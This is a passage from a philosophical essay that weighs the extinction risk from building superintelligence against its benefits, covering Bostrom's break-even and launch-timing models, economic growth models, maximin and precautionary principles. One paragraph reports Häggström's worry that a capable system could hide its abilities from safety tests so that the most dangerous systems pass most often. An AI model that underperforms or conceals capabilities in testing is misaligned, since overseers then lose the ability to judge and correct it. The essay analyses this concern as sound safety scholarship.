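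Some defenders of expected utility reply that winning nothing is worse when you could have had $2,400 for certain, because you would regret your choice, so the two choices involve different outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply could make the theory trivial. If people can always redescribe outcomes this way, no choice will ever count as irrational.

Pettigrew thinks expected utility theory is wrong. He imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. She can go to a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or to one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but Pettigrew thinks she could rationally choose the first, and he prefers a theory that lets her give worse outcomes extra weight. The adviser's choice has the same form. At a 50% risk of extinction, Build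 has an expected value of 50. If Hold back were worth 49, the adviser could choose it because she gives worse outcomes extra weight, without changing her mind about how bad or how likely extinction is.

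## How much extinction risk do published models find worth taking?

Several researchers have tried to replace invented numbers like the adviser's with estimates, and their break-even risks for advanced AI range from about 0.001% to 97%. They mostly agree with her about how to do the calculation, but they disagree about how good success would be and what humanity loses if it dies out.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

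The 97% comes from Bostrom, who compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Refusing the operation isn't safe, because the patient can then expect only several more months, with a small but growing risk each day of a fatal heart attack. The operation is far more dangerous than any single day of waiting, but if it works, the patient gets many healthy years. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. Some critics of AI development instead compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, where anyone who refuses to play is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

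His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as

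(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means as long as x is below about 97%. This is the adviser's break-even calculation with years of life as the values. If success is worth 100, as in her table, Hold back is worth just under 3 instead of 40.

Bostrom also gives a general version, in which launching is better if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. If life after the launch were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%. The number of extra years matters much more. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

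Someone who values every year of life equally can doubt that superintelligence would cure ageing and still have a break-even risk well above 33%. Suppose they give the 1,400 years only a 10% chance and otherwise expect 60. Their average is then 194 years, 140 of which come from the 10% chance, and their break-even risk is 79%.

Discounting greatly reduces the value of the long life. Bostrom's later models include a 3% discount rate, which means that people care less about years that are further away. A year of life ten years from now counts for about three-quarters as much as a year now, and a year in the 2300s counts for almost nothing. An ordinary remaining life is then worth about 18 years by his formulas, and the long life about 33. This makes the long life worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, down from 35 times as much, and the break-even risk for launching immediately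 drops from 97% to 44%.

### How long to wait

A heart patient can also postpone the operation in the hope of a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing models, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while about 2.5% of people die each year from ordinary causes. If the launch happens after t years, expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

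The first part is the years people live before the launch. The second part is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Here p0 is the initial risk, and r is the rate at which research reduces it.

If the initial risk is 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 700 years. The best choice is to wait about nine years, until the risk has fallen to 32%, which raises life expectancy to 774 years. A few more decades of research would make the launch far safer, but at that point another year would cut the risk by only about 1.6 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people would die, and each of them would lose a 68% chance of the long life. Averaged over everyone, that is a loss of about 1.7 percentage points, slightly more than the research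 would gain.

Slow progress in safety research can be an argument for launching sooner, because waiting then does little to reduce the risk. With a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom's model favors launching immediately if research removes only 1% of the risk each year. If research removes half the risk each year, the best delay is about four years, because by then the risk is down to 3%. With a starting risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile only if research removes more than about 9% of the risk each year. Häggström is appalled that Bostrom in some cases recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk. The formula gives that result when safety research is making no progress at all. At a 99% risk with no progress, the result is never to launch.

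Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The table shows the best delay at an initial risk of 50%, worked out from his formulas. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | Research removes 5% of the risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | Launch now | 9 years |
| Later years count less (3% discount rate) | 29 years | 15 years |
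| Life after success is twice as good | Launch now | 6 years |
| Each extra year adds less than the one before | 4 years | 9 years |

The first column goes from launching now to waiting 29 years and back to launching now because of two numbers that nobody can measure very well. Bostrom describes his basic result as robust, and most of the delays he finds are shorter than a working life. But a government could not clearly determine from these models whether to launch this year or in a generation.

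The last row is about risk aversion. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately, so he uses estimates from health economics to make the value of a life rise more slowly than its length. Under his middle estimate, doubling a life makes it about 67% more valuable. Someone with those preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death and a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life. I doubt many people would take that bet either, so the estimate may understate risk aversion for gambles this large.

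### Pauses and tests

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system exists that could be launched, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help with the research, instead of practising on weaker ones. He expects very fast progress for weeks or months after that, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown. Most of the benefit of waiting therefore comes from a short pause just before launch. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years, and if the decision-maker can also speed up the earlier stage, it is often best to do so. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case a launchable system would normally take five years to arrive, and the best launch date is 1.3 years from the start.

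The plan depends on someone being able to pause at the right moment. Bostrom says that no one knows which developer is ahead, and that any lead is a matter of months. A developer that paused alone for two years would probably lose its lead before the pause ended, so the longer pauses would need cooperation between rivals. A government that sped up development because of this model and then couldn't arrange the pause would take on the risk of faster development without the safety benefit of the pause.

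The models' results also depend on how quickly people die while they wait. If an anti-ageing treatment were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because the wait would carry less risk of death than ten years of waiting does now. He treats this as a variation on the main model and doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is without superintelligence. That omission favours an early launch, since people who expect medicine to improve anyway have more reason to wait.

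In his most elaborate model, the decision-maker uses test results to decide when to launch. The decision-maker doesn't know how likely the system is to cause catastrophe and gives equal probability to seven possible risks, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Researchers run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. A system with a 40% risk has a 40% chance of failing a test. By the first test, safety work has brought the average risk down to 40%. A pass then lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Under the best plans, the decision-maker launches early if the system keeps passing and continues safety work if it doesn't. Most of these plans still involve a short expected delay.

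These tests are crude, and Bostrom says they can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They might also be less reliable in practice than in the model, where a dangerous system never tries to pass. Häggström worries that a clever system could hide its abilities from its testers, so that the most dangerous systems would pass most often. If he is right, a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety than it is in the model, and might even be misleading.

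Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody can just choose a launch date. A badly designed pause could push development into secret military programmes or less cooperative countries. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress more explosive when it ended, or the pause could become a permanent ban. The best launch date also differs between people. Old, sick or poor people have less to lose from an early launch, and anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should prefer a shorter delay than the models recommend.

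### What wealth is worth

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) describes a simple version of the model in which AI makes growth extremely fast but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. People with what economists call log utility would accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction, roughly the total risk over 40 years, in return for consuming 50 times as much. That gain would be enormous, since income per person in the United States only doubled over the past 40 years, but a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is still a startling risk to accept.

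The result depends heavily on how fast extra wealth loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for the utility of consuming an amount C:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

θ measures risk aversion. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. When θ is 2, it becomes 1 − 1/C, which can never exceed 1. Someone whose utility is already 0.9 can then gain at most 0.1 from any amount of wealth, so no fortune could justify more than a 10% risk of death. Jones finds that his models become quite conservative once θ is 2 or more. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary for non-economists, Houlden (2024) writes that the acceptable risk in Jones's model depends mainly on θ, how much growth AI brings and how dangerous AI is.

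According to Bostrom's summary, Jones also finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces ordinary deaths as well. This helps explain why Bostrom's numbers are so high. A rich person gains little from spending more each year but still gains a lot from living longer.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses the same utility formula but reaches much more cautious results. Growiec and Prettner assume the economy grows 1.75% a year if humans stay in charge. It could grow perhaps 30% a year if AI took over the main decisions, because slow human decision-making would no longer hold it back. But if AI takes over and its goals don't match human welfare, everyone dies immediately. A benevolent planner who discounts people's future consumption decides whether to take the gamble. The table shows the results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. The last column is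 for a different gamble, in which extinction is certain but comes later.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(In the text of their paper, Growiec and Prettner give the third risk as 0.0028%, but their own results show a proportion of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

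In the first row, θ is 0.7 and endless 30% growth has infinite value, so the planner would accept a 99.9% chance of killing everyone, which is absurd. The log planner would agree to humanity's certain extinction in 42 years, within the lifetime of most people now alive, in return for great wealth until then. I take these results as evidence against using these values of θ for extinction. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support, but they admit that people's revealed attitudes to money may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

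Their cautious results also have a weakness. They set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and their published figures fit people today consuming about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks more like a number of dollars than a multiple of what people need to survive. When people start so far above the minimum and θ is 1.5 or 2, life is already almost as good as the formula allows, so growth can add almost nothing. If people today consumed 50 times the minimum instead, the same formulas would give an acceptable risk of about 9% when θ is 1.5 and about 1% when θ is 2. Both are still well below 45%, so curvature matters a great deal, but the tiny percentages in the table shouldn't be taken literally.

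Growiec and Prettner's main conclusion, that the world should spend much more on AI safety, doesn't depend on these exact numbers. Even a planner who would accept the extinction risk would pay a lot to reduce it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that humanity could learn the answers to its greatest questions. He said that his own might be as high as 2%, a personal judgement that he didn't derive from a model. A LessWrong post, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, points out that Jones in effect calculates the ideal Faust parameter under different assumptions.

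One can also start with an acceptable risk and calculate θ from it. Most people have never thought about θ, and may find this easier than choosing a value directly. In Growiec and Prettner's model, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, a planner with Aaronson's 2% limit would have a θ of about 1.3. The comparison is loose, because Aaronson was thinking of knowledge, not wealth. Anyone who finds 45% outrageous has a reason to reject log utility here, even though economists find it convenient.

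### Everyone dying and humanity ending

Without a cure for ageing, everyone now alive will die whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. But people normally die at different times and leave behind children, friends and unfinished work for others to take up, whereas extinction leaves nobody behind. Bostrom's models count only the years that living people get and how good those years are, so in them eight billion deaths in one day and eight billion deaths spread over a century differ only in when people die.

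The surgery comparison looks different if the patient is humanity. Humanity isn't dying of old age, and its yearly risk of death is far lower than a person's. Bostrom mentions a simpler model that Binder published in 2021, which takes this view. Each year humanity runs some risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and a successful superintelligence would end that risk. Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves humanity exposed for longer. If the yearly risk from other causes is δ and research reduces the launch risk at a rate r, humanity's chance of surviving is highest if it launches when the launch risk has fallen to

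δ / (δ + r)

Suppose research reduces the extinction risk from AI by 10% a year, and the extinction risk from other causes is 0.1% a year. Humanity should then launch AI once its risk falls to about 1%. Bostrom's undiscounted model uses almost the same formula, but replaces the 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction with the 2.5% yearly chance that a person dies. That raises the acceptable risk to about 20%. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait would be about 39 years for humanity's sake and about nine for the sake of people now alive.

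Binder's model has the opposite fault to Bostrom's, since it leaves out the 170,000 people who die each day that advanced AI is delayed. On a person-affecting view, those deaths are nearly all that matters. But comparing the two models shows how much Bostrom's result depends on whose interests it counts.

It also suggests a way for safety research to backfire. A government that thought it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war might use that figure for δ, and would then launch once the risk fell to 9%. If a new safety technique cut the risk from 15% to 8%, the government would launch about 20 years before the risk would have fallen to 1%, the level at which launching is best for humanity.

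One critic of Bostrom's paper suggested imagining that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily into old age. Nobody alive would lose any years of life, so Bostrom's models would show no loss. The critic thought practically any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive today than on distant generations, and often leave those generations with debts. He is right about the spending, but people can support such budgets and still badly want distant generations to exist.

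### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's replies

Häggström makes the same point about what people want. Bostrom says that grandparents might prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and that young people might prefer an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so the two roughly cancel out. But this covers only concern for people already alive. Häggström cares about future generations, and Bostrom's calculation leaves that out. The omission is odd even on a person-affecting view, because a view that counts what existing people want should also count Häggström's wish for humanity to continue.

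Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in the models. Asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he thinks most people wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would find the question absurd. He offers no survey, and people often give poor first answers to strange questions. A defender of the models could say that people are confused and would want the gamble if they thought it through. Häggström calls that paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes imposing a 95% chance of killing everyone in order to give people very long lives. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which is a separate objection because a gamble can be good for people who never agreed to it.

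Häggström objects most angrily to the way Bostrom limits the paper. Bostrom says that he is considering only existing people and that no policy follows, and Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". In his view, readers will come away thinking that Bostrom favours a quick launch, and Bostrom will be able to say that he was only working out what one view implies.

In replies to readers, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. He added that philosophers often work out what follows from a position without adopting it, and that several of his earlier papers did this for the impersonal view. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but a weaker defence of the abstract's first sentence, which says that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette". Whether that is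 true depends on which view is right, but the sentence includes no such condition.

Another reader objected to the 97% figure. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of the population expected to die. The simple model therefore rates a 97% chance of killing everyone exactly as highly as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Most people would think the second launch monstrous. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the gamble with extinction is worse, because the 3% who survive the second launch could have children.

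Bostrom answered that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that launching raises life expectancy up to that point under the simple model's assumptions. That model leaves out diminishing returns and the distribution of benefits, so he built the others. He also thought that killing people chosen by lot might be morally different from letting technology advance, and pointed out that such killing would leave the dead and the survivors very unequal. The reader accepted the correction but said that the same problem affects the later models at lower percentages. In the example with a 50% initial risk and 5% yearly progress, launching is still worthwhile in the model at a 32% risk.

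A small concern for the future is enough to change that result. The same reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the same example, they could then wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from 32% to 16%. They could still expect to live almost 700 more years.

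## Should the worst case decide when probabilities are unknown?

The break-even calculations so far all compare a risk with a threshold. Häggström thinks nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk. If he is right, the adviser can know that her threshold is 60% and still not know whether the risk is above or below it. The minister might then propose that they stop arguing about probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst case. People debated this rule, called maximin, long before they applied it to AI.

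### From Wald to Rawls

If u(a, s) is the value of option a in state s, someone who follows maximin chooses the option that maximises

min over all states s of u(a, s)

Build could be worth as little as 0, while Hold back is worth 40 in either state, so she holds back. She needs no probabilities, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that she needs only a ranking of the outcomes, not numerical values. But the rule ignores information she may have. Her choice would be the same if success were worth a million, or if holding back were worth 1.

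The statistician Abraham Wald set out his approach in a 1950 book on statistical decisions. According to Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), maximin and similar rules were the prevailing way to choose under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. Theorists then realised that these rules often lead to unacceptable choices, and most switched to maximising expected utility, using people's own degrees of belief as probabilities.

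The philosopher John Rawls revived maximin in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they had to agree on them without knowing their own talents, wealth or position. Someone using maximin would judge each society by how its worst-off members live, because she might be one of them. This reasoning leads to Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

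Harsanyi was attacking that argument, but Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, wrote that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he defended the standard without relying on the rule. So someone can accept Rawls's standard of fairness and still reject maximin as a way to decide whether to build advanced AI.

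### When maximin might make sense

Rawls didn't recommend maximin for every uncertain choice. He thought it suited situations with three features:

- Unknown probabilities: the chooser can't say how likely the outcomes are, or can only guess.
- Little interest in gains: she cares very little, if at all, about anything beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
- Unacceptable outcomes: the options that maximin rejects could turn out in ways she could hardly accept.

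He thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three were present to the highest degree.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. He imagines a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours the second gamble, and most people would probably agree, because an extra $50 isn't worth an unknown chance of being shot. If the prize in the first gamble were a cure for your child's fatal illness, the choice would be much harder, even though the worst outcomes would be unchanged.

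Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic. Otherwise, people could demand precautions against any imaginable disaster, including ones the precautions might cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks his principle fits both everyday decisions, such as buying insurance, and disputes about climate change. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects his claim that the principle matches our intuitions about such cases and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better.

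### Does AI meet the conditions?

AI meets the condition about unknown probabilities at least in part. Häggström and others offer guesses, but there are no past superintelligences to check them against. The threat is probably realistic enough too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, judged by criteria such as coherence, analogy and precedent. Resnik says that a plausible threat may still be extremely unlikely. Extinction through AI has no precedent, but Häggström describes a coherent way it could happen, and there is an analogy in how humans have driven other species extinct without hating them.

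Almost everyone would agree that extinction is unacceptable. But maximin is attractive only if the outcome it guarantees is also acceptable. Bostrom, who compares holding back to refusing life-saving surgery, would deny that Hold back guarantees an acceptable outcome.

The biggest dispute is about the gains. In the table, holding back gives up the chance of another 60 points. On Bostrom's simplest estimate of life expectancy, Hold back is worth less than 3 out of 100, so nearly all the value lies above the guaranteed minimum. On the impersonal view, Hold back might be worth 95, which leaves much less to gain by gambling. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on whose lives count, and people have to settle that before they can use maximin.

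Gardiner can argue that the condition holds for climate change because cutting emissions is expensive but manageable. Catriona McKinnon, who also defends maximin for climate policy, calls the worst result of taking precautions "Unnecessary Expenditure" and the worst result of not taking them "Methane Nightmare". Unnecessary caution about AI could do much worse than waste money, because people might die of diseases that AI would have cured.

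Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently, taking caring little for the gains to mean thinking that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Someone could then care a great deal about curing cancer and still meet the condition. But people who want to build advanced AI reject the claim that no gain could outweigh such outcomes. Anyone who thinks that no gain could outweigh even the smallest chance of extinction has also given up the continuity axiom, and hardly needs Rawls's other conditions to decide against building.

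### A job in Chicago

Harsanyi gives the best-known argument against maximin. A woman in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but she can reach Chicago in time only by plane, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome if she goes is death, and the worst outcome if she stays is a bad job, so under maximin she must stay, however safe the flight is and however much she wants to go. Harsanyi adds that someone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

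A defender of Rawls can reply that the example doesn't meet two of his conditions for using maximin. Safety records give the woman a decent estimate of the risk, and she cares a lot about the better job. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable choices, but he thinks this happens only when the option it picks has about as much expected utility as any other.

The table partly supports him. Suppose someone cares so little about the gains from AI that Hold back is worth 99 to her. Her break-even risk is then 1%, so maximising expected utility also leads her to hold back at any higher risk. The two rules will usually agree when Rawls's condition about gains holds, and Rawls doesn't recommend maximin when it fails. But maximin lets her hold back without first deciding whether the risk is 2% or 80%, which helps if she has no idea.

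Other critics call this restricted version of maximin trivial. They argue that nobody needs a principle to see that a society should remove a possible catastrophe if it can do so while giving up very little. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends a limited use of maximin, agrees that real decisions are rarely so easy. He says that eliminating the worst case for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He thinks the real question is whether to follow maximin even when it requires large sacrifices, which means dropping Rawls's condition about gains.

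### Is maximin too cautious?

Economists have also objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would choose by maximin. If not building advanced AI is safe, maximin requires refusing every risk of extinction from building it. In Growiec and Prettner's model, only a planner with infinite risk aversion would do that.

*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) illustrates the problem with a new heart drug. The drug will probably save thousands of lives over ten years, but experts think there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to the millions who would take it. Under maximin, the regulator has to reject the drug.

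Sunstein replies that these examples all contain probabilities. We think the regulator is too cautious because we know that the danger is very unlikely. Under true deep uncertainty we wouldn't know that, so we couldn't say she was giving a small risk too much weight. He concedes that the objection works when people can at least put limits on how large the risk is.

Suppose the adviser is confident that the risk of uncontrollable AI is between 1% and 50%, but can't narrow it further. The expected value of Build is then between 50 and 99, which is higher than the 40 from holding back at every probability she considers possible. Yet if she follows maximin, she still holds back. If her range runs from 1% to 90%, the expected value of Build is between 10 and 99, and she can't tell from the range alone which option is better. Maximin is much easier to defend in the wider case.

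Some critics say that deep uncertainty doesn't exist. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because they act as though they do. Phillips-Robins similarly argues that policymakers must choose something, even if it is to do nothing, and are in effect betting on the result.

Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers. We could work out probabilities from those choices, but it wouldn't follow that the dogs never face real uncertainty. The same goes for the adviser. If she holds back, we can infer that she puts the risk at 60% or more only by assuming that she maximises expected utility, and even then we would learn nothing about AI.

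Sunstein accepts that pure deep uncertainty is rare, since regulators can usually defend some range. Manski would have them report that range, because the stronger assumptions researchers use to narrow it make the answer less credible. But Sunstein thinks deep uncertainty does sometimes arise, and that we face some examples now. For instance, he doesn't think anyone has a good basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

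### What Sunstein recommends

Sunstein suggests asking how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and how much one would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first. That seems a poor choice if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10, but a much better one if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death. Answering Sunstein's questions requires some idea of how much better or worse the outcomes are, but not how likely they are.

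He also worries about the total cost. A society might face a thousand possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, along with other serious dangers, some of them 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything it had on one or two of the catastrophes and have nothing left for the dangers that were 90% likely.

Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule doesn't mean giving up too much. The minister's choice in the table doesn't clearly meet that test, because extinction is far worse than holding back, but success is also far better. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a real catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He mentions AI in this context, along with pandemics and climate change,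 but doesn't call for a ban on it. He would accept people taking too many precautions, because they would sleep better.

This is sensible advice, but "strong protective measures" could mean strict testing or a worldwide ban. Precautions that cause a long delay may also harm people dying of diseases that AI might cure. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site at the University of Texas, is less hopeful about using the precautionary principle for AI. It argues that nobody can currently judge whether it would be worse to suffer AI's harms or miss its benefits. Sunstein himself thinks no simple rule works in the hardest cases and people have to use their judgement.

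### When both options risk extinction

Harsanyi's example shows that maximin can be absurdly cautious, but it relies on his simplifying assumption that the woman could die only in a plane crash. In real life, a bus could hit her in New York. Death would then be the worst outcome of both jobs, and maximin would give her no reason to prefer either.

The Build table makes a similar assumption by giving Hold back a value of 40 in every state. Suppose there is also a state in which another threat, such as an engineered pandemic, will end humanity unless controllable AI stops it.

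| Option | AI proves controllable | AI proves uncontrollable | Another threat ends humanity unless controllable AI averts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 0 (extinction) | 100 |
| Hold back | 40 | 40 | 0 (extinction) |

Both options now have a worst case of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. Phillips-Robins finds the same problem in real policy. Various measures can make a disastrous pandemic less likely, but none can rule it out, so a policymaker who looks only at worst cases has no reason to prefer one measure to another.

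The tie remains even when one risk is much larger than the other. Suppose the chance that AI proves uncontrollable is 70%, and the chance of the other threat is one in a million. Building then has an expected value of 30, and holding back has an expected value of almost 40. Most people who wanted to avoid extinction would hold back without hesitation, but maximin would allow either choice.

One could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes. Rawls favoured a rule like this for comparing societies. If two societies are equally good for the worst-off person, the rule compares how well the second-worst-off person does in each, and so on. From worst to best, Build's values are 0, 100 and 100, and Hold back's are 0, 40 and 40, so Build ranks higher.

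But the adviser could divide the state where AI proves uncontrollable into two, one where it takes over suddenly and one where it takes over gradually. Build's values would then be 0, 0, 100 and 100, and Hold back's would be 0, 40, 40 and 40, so Hold back would win. She would have described the danger in more detail without learning anything new about it. Unlike the number of people in a society, the number of states depends on how she chooses to divide them.

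### Discarding far-fetched threats

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic could also break the tie. If the adviser dismisses the other threat as far-fetched, she deletes the last column and maximin favours holding back again. If she dismisses uncontrollable AI instead, she deletes the middle column and maximin favours building. If she thinks both threats are realistic, the tie remains. The result therefore depends on which threats she considers realistic, and maximin doesn't help her decide that.

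She would struggle to justify taking an AI takeover seriously while dismissing every other threat. Large asteroids have hit the Earth before, and scientists understand fairly well what another would do, so by Resnik's criteria an asteroid strike is at least as plausible as an AI takeover. We might not need advanced AI to stop an asteroid, but an engineered pandemic is harder to dismiss on that ground. If such threats had even a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, the chance over a century would be almost 10%.

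The adviser could set a minimum probability and ignore every threat below it. Phillips-Robins objects that setting this threshold properly requires numbers, and that anyone who has the numbers might as well use them to weigh costs and benefits. This goes a little too far, because the adviser might be confident that an asteroid is very unlikely to wipe out humanity this century, yet have no idea whether the risk from AI is 5% or 50%. She could then apply a threshold even though she couldn't do the full cost-benefit calculation.

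However, a threshold can make a tiny change in her beliefs matter far too much. Suppose she sets it at 1% and thinks there is at least a 50% chance that AI would be uncontrollable. If she raises her estimate of the other threat from 0.9% to 1.1%, maximin goes from favouring Hold back to being indifferent, even though AI is still by far the greater danger.

To the complaint that precaution leads to paralysis when there is danger on both sides, its defenders reply that the possible harms of acting and not acting are rarely equal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. That is often true, but with advanced AI both harms are extinction, so they can differ only in how likely they are.

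The adviser may be able to judge which threat is more likely without assigning a probability to either. She could then reject whichever option is more likely to end in catastrophe. The philosopher Martin Peterson has argued that precise versions of this idea conflict with other requirements of rational choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) extends his results to cases where people can't compare all the probabilities or values.

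One version of the rule permits either of two options if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose two ways of building AI carry the same risk of extinction, but the second is more likely to lead to a wonderful future instead of a mediocre one. We should surely choose the second, but this version permits either.

Stewart admits that a defender of precaution could drop the part about equal risks, but also proves a result against a version without it. A more practical problem with dropping it is that, if the adviser always rejected the option with the greater risk of extinction, a difference between 10% and 10.1% would override everything else she cared about.

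### Does the acceptance condition do better?

In the original table, the acceptance condition, like maximin, required anyone who couldn't bear extinction to hold back. With the third state added, it rules out both options for the adviser if she can't bear extinction, just as it ruled out both surgery and no surgery for the patient who couldn't accept death.

She can't obey it, because not building is holding back. Stewart mentions that some decision theorists avoid having no permissible choice by assuming that people can always abstain or keep the status quo. That doesn't help here, because the condition forbids abstaining.

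Now suppose the adviser is sincerely willing to accept extinction. The condition no longer forbids either option, so she may build even if the risk is 99%. Yeatman's rule also left her free to do what she wanted, but that didn't matter much because the worst she expected was living in a basement. An adviser choosing for everyone needs a reason to prefer one option to the other, and the condition doesn't give her one, whether or not she has accepted extinction.

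She might soften the condition so that an option is forbidden only if she can't bear its worst outcome *and* another option avoids outcomes that bad. Simon Caney argues for action on climate change in a similar way. He thinks we must not risk violating human rights when we have an alternative that doesn't risk it. The softer condition would no longer require the impossible, but it would permit both Build and Hold back, because neither avoids the risk of extinction.

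### Counting only the risk one adds

A more promising change is to limit the condition to risks that a person's own act would create. A government that builds an AI that kills everyone has caused extinction, but if it holds back and a pandemic kills everyone, it has only failed to prevent extinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view, that governments' duty not to harm their people outranks their duty to do them good. Under the limited condition, an adviser who couldn't bear extinction would have to reject Build but could choose Hold back, so she would have an answer again.

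But the limited condition sometimes gives a bad answer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that another threat will end humanity unless controllable AI averts it, and only a 1% chance that AI will prove uncontrollable. Building AI would make humanity much safer, but the condition forbids it because AI adds a new way for everyone to die. It would also stop a surgeon who couldn't bear to cause a patient's death from performing an operation with a 2% risk of death, even if the patient would almost certainly die without it.

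She could count only the net increase in risk, which would allow building if it removed more danger than it added. That gives a better answer in this case, but she would have to compare the probabilities of the two threats, and the acceptance condition was supposed to work without probabilities.

It can also be hard to say how much risk someone adds. If a rival company is about to build the same system, a developer might argue that building it first adds no risk, and the rival could argue the same. Both could then satisfy the limited condition and still together cause a disaster that neither was willing to accept.

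Holding back can also create new dangers. A government trying to enforce a worldwide ban on building advanced AI might have to threaten other countries, which could conceivably start a nuclear war that ended humanity. The government would be partly responsible for that war. If any added risk of extinction is enough to rule out an option, the limited condition forbids enforcing the ban as well as building advanced AI.

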